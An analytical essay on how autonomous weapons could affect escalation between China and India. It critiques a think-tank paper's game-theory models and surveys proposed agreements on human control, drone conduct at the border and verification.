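In May 2026, the Centre for Land Warfare Studies, a think tank in New Delhi, published a paper by Arjun Uppal on autonomous weapons and escalation with China. Uppal thinks these weapons are still several years from dominating a battlefield but already create three kinds of instability. First, states deploy them before they are reliable, for fear of falling behind. Second, a small deviation by a swarm can look like an attack during a crisis, which further shrinks an already narrow margin between peace and war. Third, bad data or deliberate deception can lead to fighting that neither side intended.

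Evidence from the border gives some support to each point. India's drone units are growing quickly, though its known orders are for drones that people fly. The margin between peace and war is narrow in that hostile patrols meet often, but even the deaths of at least 24 soldiers in one night did not start a war. Miscalculation is the best supported of the three points, because the two armies already disagree about which patrols are intruding.

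Uppal illustrates the danger with a scenario in which Chinese soldiers patrolling in heavy fog cross the line by accident, and India's autonomous weapons treat the crossing as hostile and attack them. According to a figure he cites, the accuracy of autonomous systems sometimes falls as low as 90 per cent. If a sentry system wrongly classified one in ten harmless patrols as hostile, it would classify 20 as targets in a season with 200 harmless patrols.

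Uppal uses the scenario mainly to ask whether responsibility would fall on the commander and operator who enabled the attack or on the institution, which would have to show that its doctrine, safeguards and chosen level of autonomy were appropriate. He prefers to hold the institution responsible as long as the harm was unintended, partly to protect commanders in a crisis. He also worries that if the roles were reversed, China could blame an "algorithmic error" while demanding that India show restraint.

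Protecting commanders from punishment could make the crisis harder to end. China would want evidence that India had not ordered the killings, and punishing named officers would be more convincing than reviewing doctrine. India dismissed three officers after accidentally launching a missile into Pakistan. American experts in the study by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg thought retaliation more justified when an accidental killing involved AI. If India told China that its software was at fault and no one would be punished, many Chinese would probably see this as the same excuse that Uppal fears Beijing would make.

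### A prisoner's dilemma without a second strike

In Uppal's first game, each country either defends or pre-empts. If both defend, each gets 2, and if both pre-empt, each gets 1. If only one pre-empts, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. (The paper also gives India's payoff when only China pre-empts as 1, but only 0 produces the prisoner's dilemma he describes.) Each country does better by pre-empting, whatever the other does, so both pre-empt and get 1.

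This is the game from the first section with *t*, the value of attacking a rival that waits, set at 3. In that section, 3 was the value of a first strike certain to disarm the opponent, which a secure second strike is meant to rule out. If the strike had only a 20 per cent chance of disarming the opponent, attacking would be worth 1.4, and each country would prefer to wait as long as it trusted the other to wait.

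A payoff of 3 is more plausible if the game describes seizing a ridge rather than launching a nuclear strike, because the attacker gains land even if all the enemy's missiles survive. But the payoff must also account for the risk of escalation. If the ridge is worth one extra point and a nuclear war would subtract 1,000 points, a chance of nuclear war above one in 1,000 outweighs the gain. Leaders who thought the chance was lower might still take the ridge, so the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons protects better against a major war than against a small advance.

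Uppal then changes the payoffs to show the effect of autonomous weapons. If China attacks while India waits, India's weapons strike back immediately, so China gets 1 instead of 3 and India gets 1 instead of 0. Uppal makes the same change for the case where India attacks first.

| | Both wait | Only one attacks | Both attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 2 each | 3 to the attacker, 0 to the other | 1 each |
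| With immediate autonomous retaliation | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |

His payoffs imply that autonomous weapons make escalation less rational, although he concludes the opposite. In the revised game, attacking always yields 1. Waiting yields 2 if the rival also waits and 1 if it attacks, so waiting is never worse, and is better if there is any chance the rival will wait. Immediate retaliation removes the reward for a surprise attack, just as a secure second strike does.

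What the revised game leaves out is the possibility that India's weapons retaliate against an attack that never happened.

### The sequential game and a machine's first move

In Uppal's second game, the countries take turns. State 1 accepts the status quo or makes a threat. If it makes a threat, State 2 concedes or escalates. If State 2 escalates, State 1 gives up or goes to war.

| Outcome | State 1 | State 2 |
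|---|---|---|
| State 1 accepts the status quo | 0 | 0 |
| State 1 threatens and State 2 concedes | +1 | −2 |
| State 1 threatens, State 2 escalates, State 1 gives up | −2 | +1 |
| State 1 threatens, State 2 escalates, State 1 goes to war | −1 | −1 |

Solving such a game means working backwards from the last decision. If State 2 has escalated, State 1 chooses war, because −1 is better than −2. State 2 can foresee this, so it escalates, which brings it −1, rather than conceding, which would bring it −2. State 1 can foresee that a threat would therefore bring it −1, so it accepts the status quo, which brings it 0.

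The result is peace because State 2 would fight. Uppal marks this solution in his diagram, but concludes in the text that both states escalate by default. He labels India as State 1 at first and China as State 1 later, but the solution is the same either way.

The peaceful outcome depends on the payoffs, which Uppal chose. Suppose the threat concerned a patch of empty hillside, and State 2 would lose only 0.5 by conceding it. State 2 would then concede, so State 1 would make the threat and gain 1. Indian critics accuse China of doing something similar along the border by taking ground in pieces too small to fight over. This is a problem for India, but the game still ends in a concession rather than a war.

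Uppal's conclusion does hold if a machine makes the first move. He imagines a swarm crossing the Line of Actual Control and the other side's weapons engaging it as programmed. State 2 sees a threat that State 1's government never chose to make, so the game starts at State 2's decision. State 2 escalates, State 1 goes to war, and both get −1. Both governments would have preferred 0, and State 1's government would have kept the peace if it had made the first decision itself.

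The two governments could still avoid escalation in a slightly extended model, where State 2 can wait for an explanation before deciding what to do. If the intrusion was an accident, State 1 withdraws its drones and both states return to 0. If it was deliberate, State 1 uses the delay to take what it wanted and State 2 gets −2. Let *p* be the chance that the intrusion was deliberate. Waiting is worth −2*p* to State 2 and escalating is worth −1, so State 2 should wait if *p* is below one half.

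In the earlier example of a stray missile, the chance that a launch was deliberate was about 9 per cent on a quiet day, so State 2 would wait, and 99 per cent in a crisis, so it would escalate. But if State 2's own weapons respond automatically, nobody estimates *p*, and an intrusion starts a fight even on the quietest day. Escalation is therefore the default when both the intrusion and the response are automatic. This claim is much narrower than Uppal's, and it applies to a local battle, since the governments would still have many decisions to make before anyone used nuclear weapons.

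### From a drone clash to a nuclear alert

A border clash would have to pass through several stages before either country readied its nuclear forces.

| Stage | What could stop it there |
|---|---|
| Drones fire on each other or on a patrol | Operators who must approve each shot, and the accords against opening fire |
| Soldiers join in | Meetings and calls between local commanders |
| The fighting spreads along the border | Mountains, winter and the difficulty of supplying troops |
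| Aircraft or missiles strike bases far from the border | The distance of nuclear forces from the line, and leaders' reluctance to attack them |
| One side readies nuclear weapons | No-first-use pledges, warheads in storage, and talks between leaders |

If only drones are lost, both governments can wait, as India and Pakistan did over individual drones in May 2025. But Indians in the survey by Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald showed less of this restraint than Americans did. Restraint would be even harder if a soldier died.

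Talks between commanders are useful but not reliable. Senior officers agreed on 6 June 2020 to pull their troops back, but the two armies clashed at Galwan nine days later while carrying out that agreement. Talks after the clash helped stop the fighting from spreading. Because talks happen at human speed, they can do little about the first minutes of a clash between machines.

Nationalism could push both sides to escalate. In *After the Border Clash, Will China-India Competition Go Nuclear?* (Dalton, Zhao and Gupta, 2020), Dalton and Zhao point out that Xi's praise of "fighting spirit" exposes Chinese officials and border guards to criticism at home if they compromise. They also note that Narendra Modi has alluded to nuclear weapons in past crises with Pakistan.

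The Chinese experts whom Dalton and Zhao interviewed expected the mountains to keep a border war small. They thought neither army could quickly overwhelm the other, which reduces the pressure on a losing side to consider nuclear weapons. But some thought India was preparing for short, intense wars, in which leaders would have less time to think and might lose their sensors early.

The terrain is also becoming less of an obstacle. In November 2026, the Indian Air Force landed a heavy Il-76 transport at Nyoma in eastern Ladakh, 13,629 feet above sea level (Rana, 2026, *What IAF's Gajraj landing at Nyoma, the border with China, means*). India had barely used the airstrip for decades after 1962 and reopened it only in 2025, after an upgrade. China has also built roads and airfields on its side. Drones could deliver supplies and carry out attacks where there are no roads.

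The distance between the border and the nuclear forces is the best protection against an accident. Gupta notes that no Chinese base thought to hold nuclear-capable missiles that could reach India is near the contested line, and that neither country has adopted tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. A malfunctioning border drone could not reach these bases. A government would have to send aircraft or missiles deep into the other country to attack them, and a senior leader would almost certainly have to approve it.

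Distance from the border protects India's nuclear forces less than China's. The Chinese missile brigade at Korla is roughly 1,000 kilometres from the border, while India's Ambala air base, which Dalton and Zhao cite as a base with a possible nuclear role, is about 250 kilometres away. A border conflict is therefore most likely to lead to a nuclear alert if China strikes an airfield with conventional weapons and India mistakes the strike for an attack on its nuclear deterrent.

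China and India store most of their warheads away from their missiles and aircraft, as The Diplomat's *South Asia’s Nuclear Dilemma in the Age of the Intelligent Bomb* also describes. This gives leaders time to talk before either side can use those warheads. But moving them would be easy to notice, and the other side could take it as preparation for an attack.

Uppal overlooks part of this restraint when he describes the two countries' nuclear policies as opposites, with no first use on India's side and launch on warning on China's. China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first since its first nuclear test in 1964. The Pentagon thinks China is moving towards launch on warning, but China has not declared that policy, so Uppal is comparing India's stated policy with China's suspected plans. An Indian officer who accepted the comparison would have more reason to fear a Chinese first strike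 than one who relied on China's declared doctrine.

Specialists disagree about whether the risk of nuclear use is growing. Dalton and Zhao thought in 2020 that it was very low but rising, because of nationalism, better roads and weapons that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Gupta thought it had hardly changed, since both sides had limited aims on the border and had avoided a large war there for more than five decades. But that record comes from armies that fight with clubs, so it is weaker evidence of what would happen if they sent armed machines to patrol the same ground.

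A rough calculation shows why both views are reasonable. Suppose a clash must pass through five stages to reach a nuclear alert, with a one in five chance of passing each. If those chances are independent, the chance of an alert is about one in 3,000. But they probably aren't independent, because an angry public or a broken hotline makes every stage easier to pass. If a crisis raised the chance of passing each stage to one half, the chance of an alert would be one in 32, roughly a hundred times higher.

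Autonomous weapons would mainly increase the number of clashes and the chance that a clash passes the first two stages. If the weapons doubled the number of clashes and changed nothing else, they would double the risk of a nuclear alert. They could raise that risk much further if the extra clashes happened in a crisis, when officers on both sides would be least willing to believe that a machine had made a mistake.

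## Agreements on human control and autonomous weapons

China and India have no agreement with each other on autonomous weapons or on AI in their nuclear forces. Most diplomacy on these subjects has taken place at the United Nations or between the United States and China. Governments have mainly discussed keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches and regulating weapons that choose their own targets. Academics and former officials have proposed narrower rules, for example on how drones should behave when they meet. An agreement makes nuclear war less likely only if it prevents one of the ways such a war could start, and a suspicious rival will want a way to tell whether the other side is cheating.

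### Promises about nuclear launches

At a 2022 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain, France and the United States promised to keep humans in control of every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed more narrowly that humans should control the decision itself.

The 2022 promise covers critical actions at every step from detecting an attack to ordering a launch, while the 2024 promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* similarly separates a president's exercise of authority over nuclear weapons from the wider nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system. Xi could still keep his 2024 promise to Biden by approving a launch himself, even if software had assessed the warning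 and written the advice.

In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, China called for human control of "relevant weapon systems", a phrase its diplomats had used at the UN in 2021. The phrase could cover nuclear weapons, but China would decide which systems are relevant. Saalman takes the change from the 2024 statement as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could shift. The change may also mean little, since the white paper dealt with arms control in general and China has not publicly withdrawn the 2024 statement.

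India has made no equivalent promise. A joint promise would face another obstacle, because China does not recognise India as a nuclear-weapon state and has avoided official talks that might imply it does.

Some sceptics think these promises forbid something no leader wants to do. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that a democratic leader who proposed giving AI control of nuclear weapons would soon lose power, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to hand over such decisions. However, the Soviet Union automated part of its launch process with Perimeter. A promise also makes it more awkward for a government to threaten automated retaliation, because it would have to break the promise publicly to make the threat credible.

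A more serious objection is that requiring human control over nuclear launches leaves most of the dangers in place. If better sensors have made a first strike more tempting, a human leader may still launch one because of a fairly small fear of attack. A leader can also act on bad advice from a machine. And drones could start a border battle that ends with Chinese missiles hitting Indian warhead depots, without either government having broken any promise about nuclear launches.

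### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. Within a week in March 2026, the number of states ready to negotiate from a draft text rose from over 40 to over 70, according to the women's peace organisation WILPF. The expert group working on the text adopted its final report on 4 September, its chair told a United Nations committee.

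The parties then met in Geneva in November but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they instead told the experts to draw up an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to them. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and quotes a diplomat from the pro-treaty side who called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse".

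The experts now have to produce a text, which is some progress. However, the states that blocked a treaty this year can do so again in 2028. Yang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, told an audience in Beijing that a global convention was unlikely in the short term.

China's position is more restrictive in principle than in practice. In a 2022 working paper, it said states should ban unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulate acceptable ones. It listed five features of an unacceptable weapon: it is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would cover almost no weapon an army would want. For example, it would not cover an armed border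 sentry with an off switch, even if its supervisor had only three seconds to reach the switch. According to Saalman, China said in 2024 that sorting weapons into these categories would require a legal instrument, so it has not ruled out binding rules.

India argued in 2025 that human judgement and oversight of autonomous weapons are essential, but it has long considered a treaty premature. In December 2023, India was one of four countries that voted against a UN General Assembly resolution expressing concern about these weapons, while China abstained.

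China and India want to keep the word "lethal" in the definition of autonomous weapons, as do the United States and Russia, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Brazil, Switzerland and others object that autonomous weapons can also destroy objects. A clash on the China-India border might begin with one drone shooting down another, and rules that cover only weapons meant to kill people might not apply to that first shot. The rules would also leave out AI-enabled sensing, such as software that finds missile launchers, because it is not a weapon.

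### The summits on military AI

Governments have also met at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which produce voluntary declarations. According to Saalman, India has endorsed none of them. Neither India nor China was among the 63 countries that endorsed the 2024 declaration in Seoul. In February 2026, only 35 countries signed the declaration at the summit in Spain. RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) notes that the United States and China refused.

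The Seoul declaration included nearly the same nuclear wording that Britain, France and the United States had used in 2022. China declined to endorse the declaration in September 2024. Two months later, Xi agreed with Biden on narrower wording, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China may have objected to the forum or to another part of the declaration, but the sequence is also consistent with China being willing to promise that humans will make the decision and preferring to say less about the warnings and advice that inform it.

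### Rules for machines that meet

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, after years in which their ships and aircraft had harassed each other and sometimes collided. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal what they were about to do, and avoid aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. It did not limit the size of either navy. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints.

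CNAS used a $100,000 grant, described in Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, to study an equivalent for autonomous craft. One workshop participant thought people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the years before. The rules might require drones to keep a minimum distance, give a recognisable signal, and fly home if they lose contact with their operators. A rival could use its own radars and cameras to check compliance, without inspecting any software.

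In his reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, suggests that China and the United States require a person to authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters. In the earlier example of drone patrols, the chance of at least one mistaken attack in a year was 84 per cent. If operators stopped nine in ten of these mistakes, the chance would fall to about 17 per cent. If they had come to trust the software and stopped only half, the chance would still be 60 per cent. The Chinese scholar Sun Chenghao warns in the same publication that human control is often a formality, with little real opportunity to intervene.

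A rival also cannot see who approved a shot. A ban on uncrewed craft firing in certain areas would be easier to check, because any shot they fired there would break it.

The 1972 agreement worked less well where the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whose waters they were in. In 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that the Soviet Union claimed and the United States insisted it had a right to cross. China and India have a similar disagreement over territory along most of their border.

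### What China and India could build on

A rule for the border would therefore have to work without an agreed line. The existing ban on firing can leave a gap where the two versions of the line are five kilometres apart, as in the earlier example. If the two armies banned armed autonomous weapons from the strip between the two versions and for two kilometres on either side, the zone would be nine kilometres wide with no gap. Neither government would have to accept the other's line, but each would have to show the other where its own line runs, and past attempts to exchange maps broke down over this.

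When the Chinese and Indian armies pulled back from several standoff sites after the Galwan clash, they created buffer zones that neither side patrolled. They could similarly designate areas, valley by valley, where no armed machine may operate without a person controlling it. The 1996 border accord could provide the basis for this rule, since its restrictions on combat aircraft already cover reconnaissance planes and "other armed aircraft". The two governments could declare that these terms include drones.

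By 2021, Chinese and Indian local commanders also had six hotlines, two each in Ladakh, Sikkim and Arunachal Pradesh, and the foreign ministers had agreed to set up another. The local hotlines are well suited to reporting a drone that has lost its link, as Indian operators did when one crossed the border near Sikkim in 2017. A call takes minutes, so it cannot prevent a machine's first shot, but it could stop reinforcements from treating that shot as the start of an attack. None of these lines was set up to explain an ambiguous missile launch, which would need a direct channel between people close to the two leaders.

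The best reason to think China and India might accept a rule on drones is that both have already accepted rules on how their troops behave at the border. Sun suggests land borders as a test case for preventing accidental escalation. But India is wary of arms control that other countries design for its region. In November 2026, only India and Israel voted against a UN committee's draft resolution on regional conventional arms control, which Pakistan and Belarus had proposed and 180 countries supported (The New Indian Express, *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control*, 2026). India would probably find it easier to accept a bilateral rule added to an existing border accord.

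### Protecting command systems and submarines

In September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presented American and Chinese views on what the two countries could do about military AI. The proposals came from unofficial talks that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. According to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026), Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University proposed banning AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Jiang also wanted a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Kahl had earlier suggested a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's NC3.

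The table compares these ideas with others from Kahl and with the older idea of limiting the pursuit of missile submarines.

| Proposed rule | Danger it addresses | What a rival could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of exercises with drone swarms | An exercise that looks like an attack | Whether the exercise matches the notice |
| A hotline for AI incidents | An accident that looks deliberate | The call, but not whether the explanation is true |
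| Codes to confirm official calls are genuine | A faked message during a crisis | Whether the caller knows the code |
| No AI attacks on NC3 | Fear of losing the ability to retaliate | Some intrusions, but not always who made them |
| No trailing of missile submarines | A disarming strike at sea | Only the trailing vessels it detects |

The NC3 rule addresses one of the most serious dangers. But Jiang's version would still allow an officer to order an attack that AI helped to plan, and Kahl's would still allow an attack that used no AI. To a leader who had lost contact with his missile crews, it would matter little whether AI was involved. A ban on any attack on nuclear command systems would make more sense, though some of China's systems also serve conventional missiles, so Indian commanders would have to give up useful targets in a conventional war.

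India has a precedent for such a rule with Pakistan, its other nuclear rival. In a 1988 agreement, the two countries promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, even in years when they fought. But those lists cover reactors and fuel plants. China and India would be much less willing to list bunkers and radio stations, because each could use the other's list to choose targets.

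A ban on trailing submarines would be almost impossible to verify, because a submarine that trails well goes undetected. A limit on large seabed arrays or drone fleets in particular waters would be more practical, because arrays and fleets are harder to hide. India would benefit from such a limit in the Bay of Bengal, and China from one near Hainan. But China's main worry near Hainan is the American navy, which has shown no interest in giving up its advantage. China would also be reluctant to restrict its submarines in the Indian Ocean in exchange for a promise from India alone.

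### The problem of checking and the temptation to cheat

Verification is harder for AI than for missiles, which inspectors can count. The same software may be installed on civilian and military networks, and a drone that uses AI looks much like one that doesn't. Kahl calls this a "double-distinguishability problem". An inspection intrusive enough to tell the difference could expose military secrets. Its result might also be out of date within hours. After an Indian inspector confirmed that a Chinese drone needed approval to fire, engineers could remove that requirement with a software update.

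Rules on visible behaviour are more promising than rules on software because a rival will notice most shots fired in a zone where shooting is banned but may never notice a changed line of code. The chance of getting caught affects whether a government has a reason to comply. For example, if it gains 1 unit from breaking a rule and loses 5 if caught, it has a reason to comply when the chance of getting caught is above 20 per cent.

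Governments also disagree about what they would be promising. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) explains that the American and Chinese teams in the unofficial talks have produced two parallel lists of definitions rather than one. Jiang warned that without a shared definition, the two countries could use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy.

American and Chinese incentives also make agreement harder. Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, while Beijing regards many American technology controls as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). But *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy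 and Schonander, 2026) argues that the dialogue should remain a modest exchange of technical practices, not an arms control negotiation, and notes that an earlier meeting, in Geneva in 2024, stalled.

These objections are weaker against rules that help a country even when its rival cheats. A drone that returns to base when its software cannot interpret a situation reduces its owner's risk of an unwanted war, whatever the rival's drones do. For this reason, the players in the CNAS and Hoover game favoured adopting safety protocols without waiting for China. India could adopt such protocols on its border with China and invite China to follow.

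The objections are strongest against limits on the search for mobile launchers. None of these proposals would stop China from using AI to look for Indian launchers in satellite images. A ban on that use would be nearly impossible to verify, because software that counts lorries for an economist can be retrained to look for launchers. India has to rely instead on changes to its own forces that don't need China's consent, such as decoys and longer-range missiles at sea.
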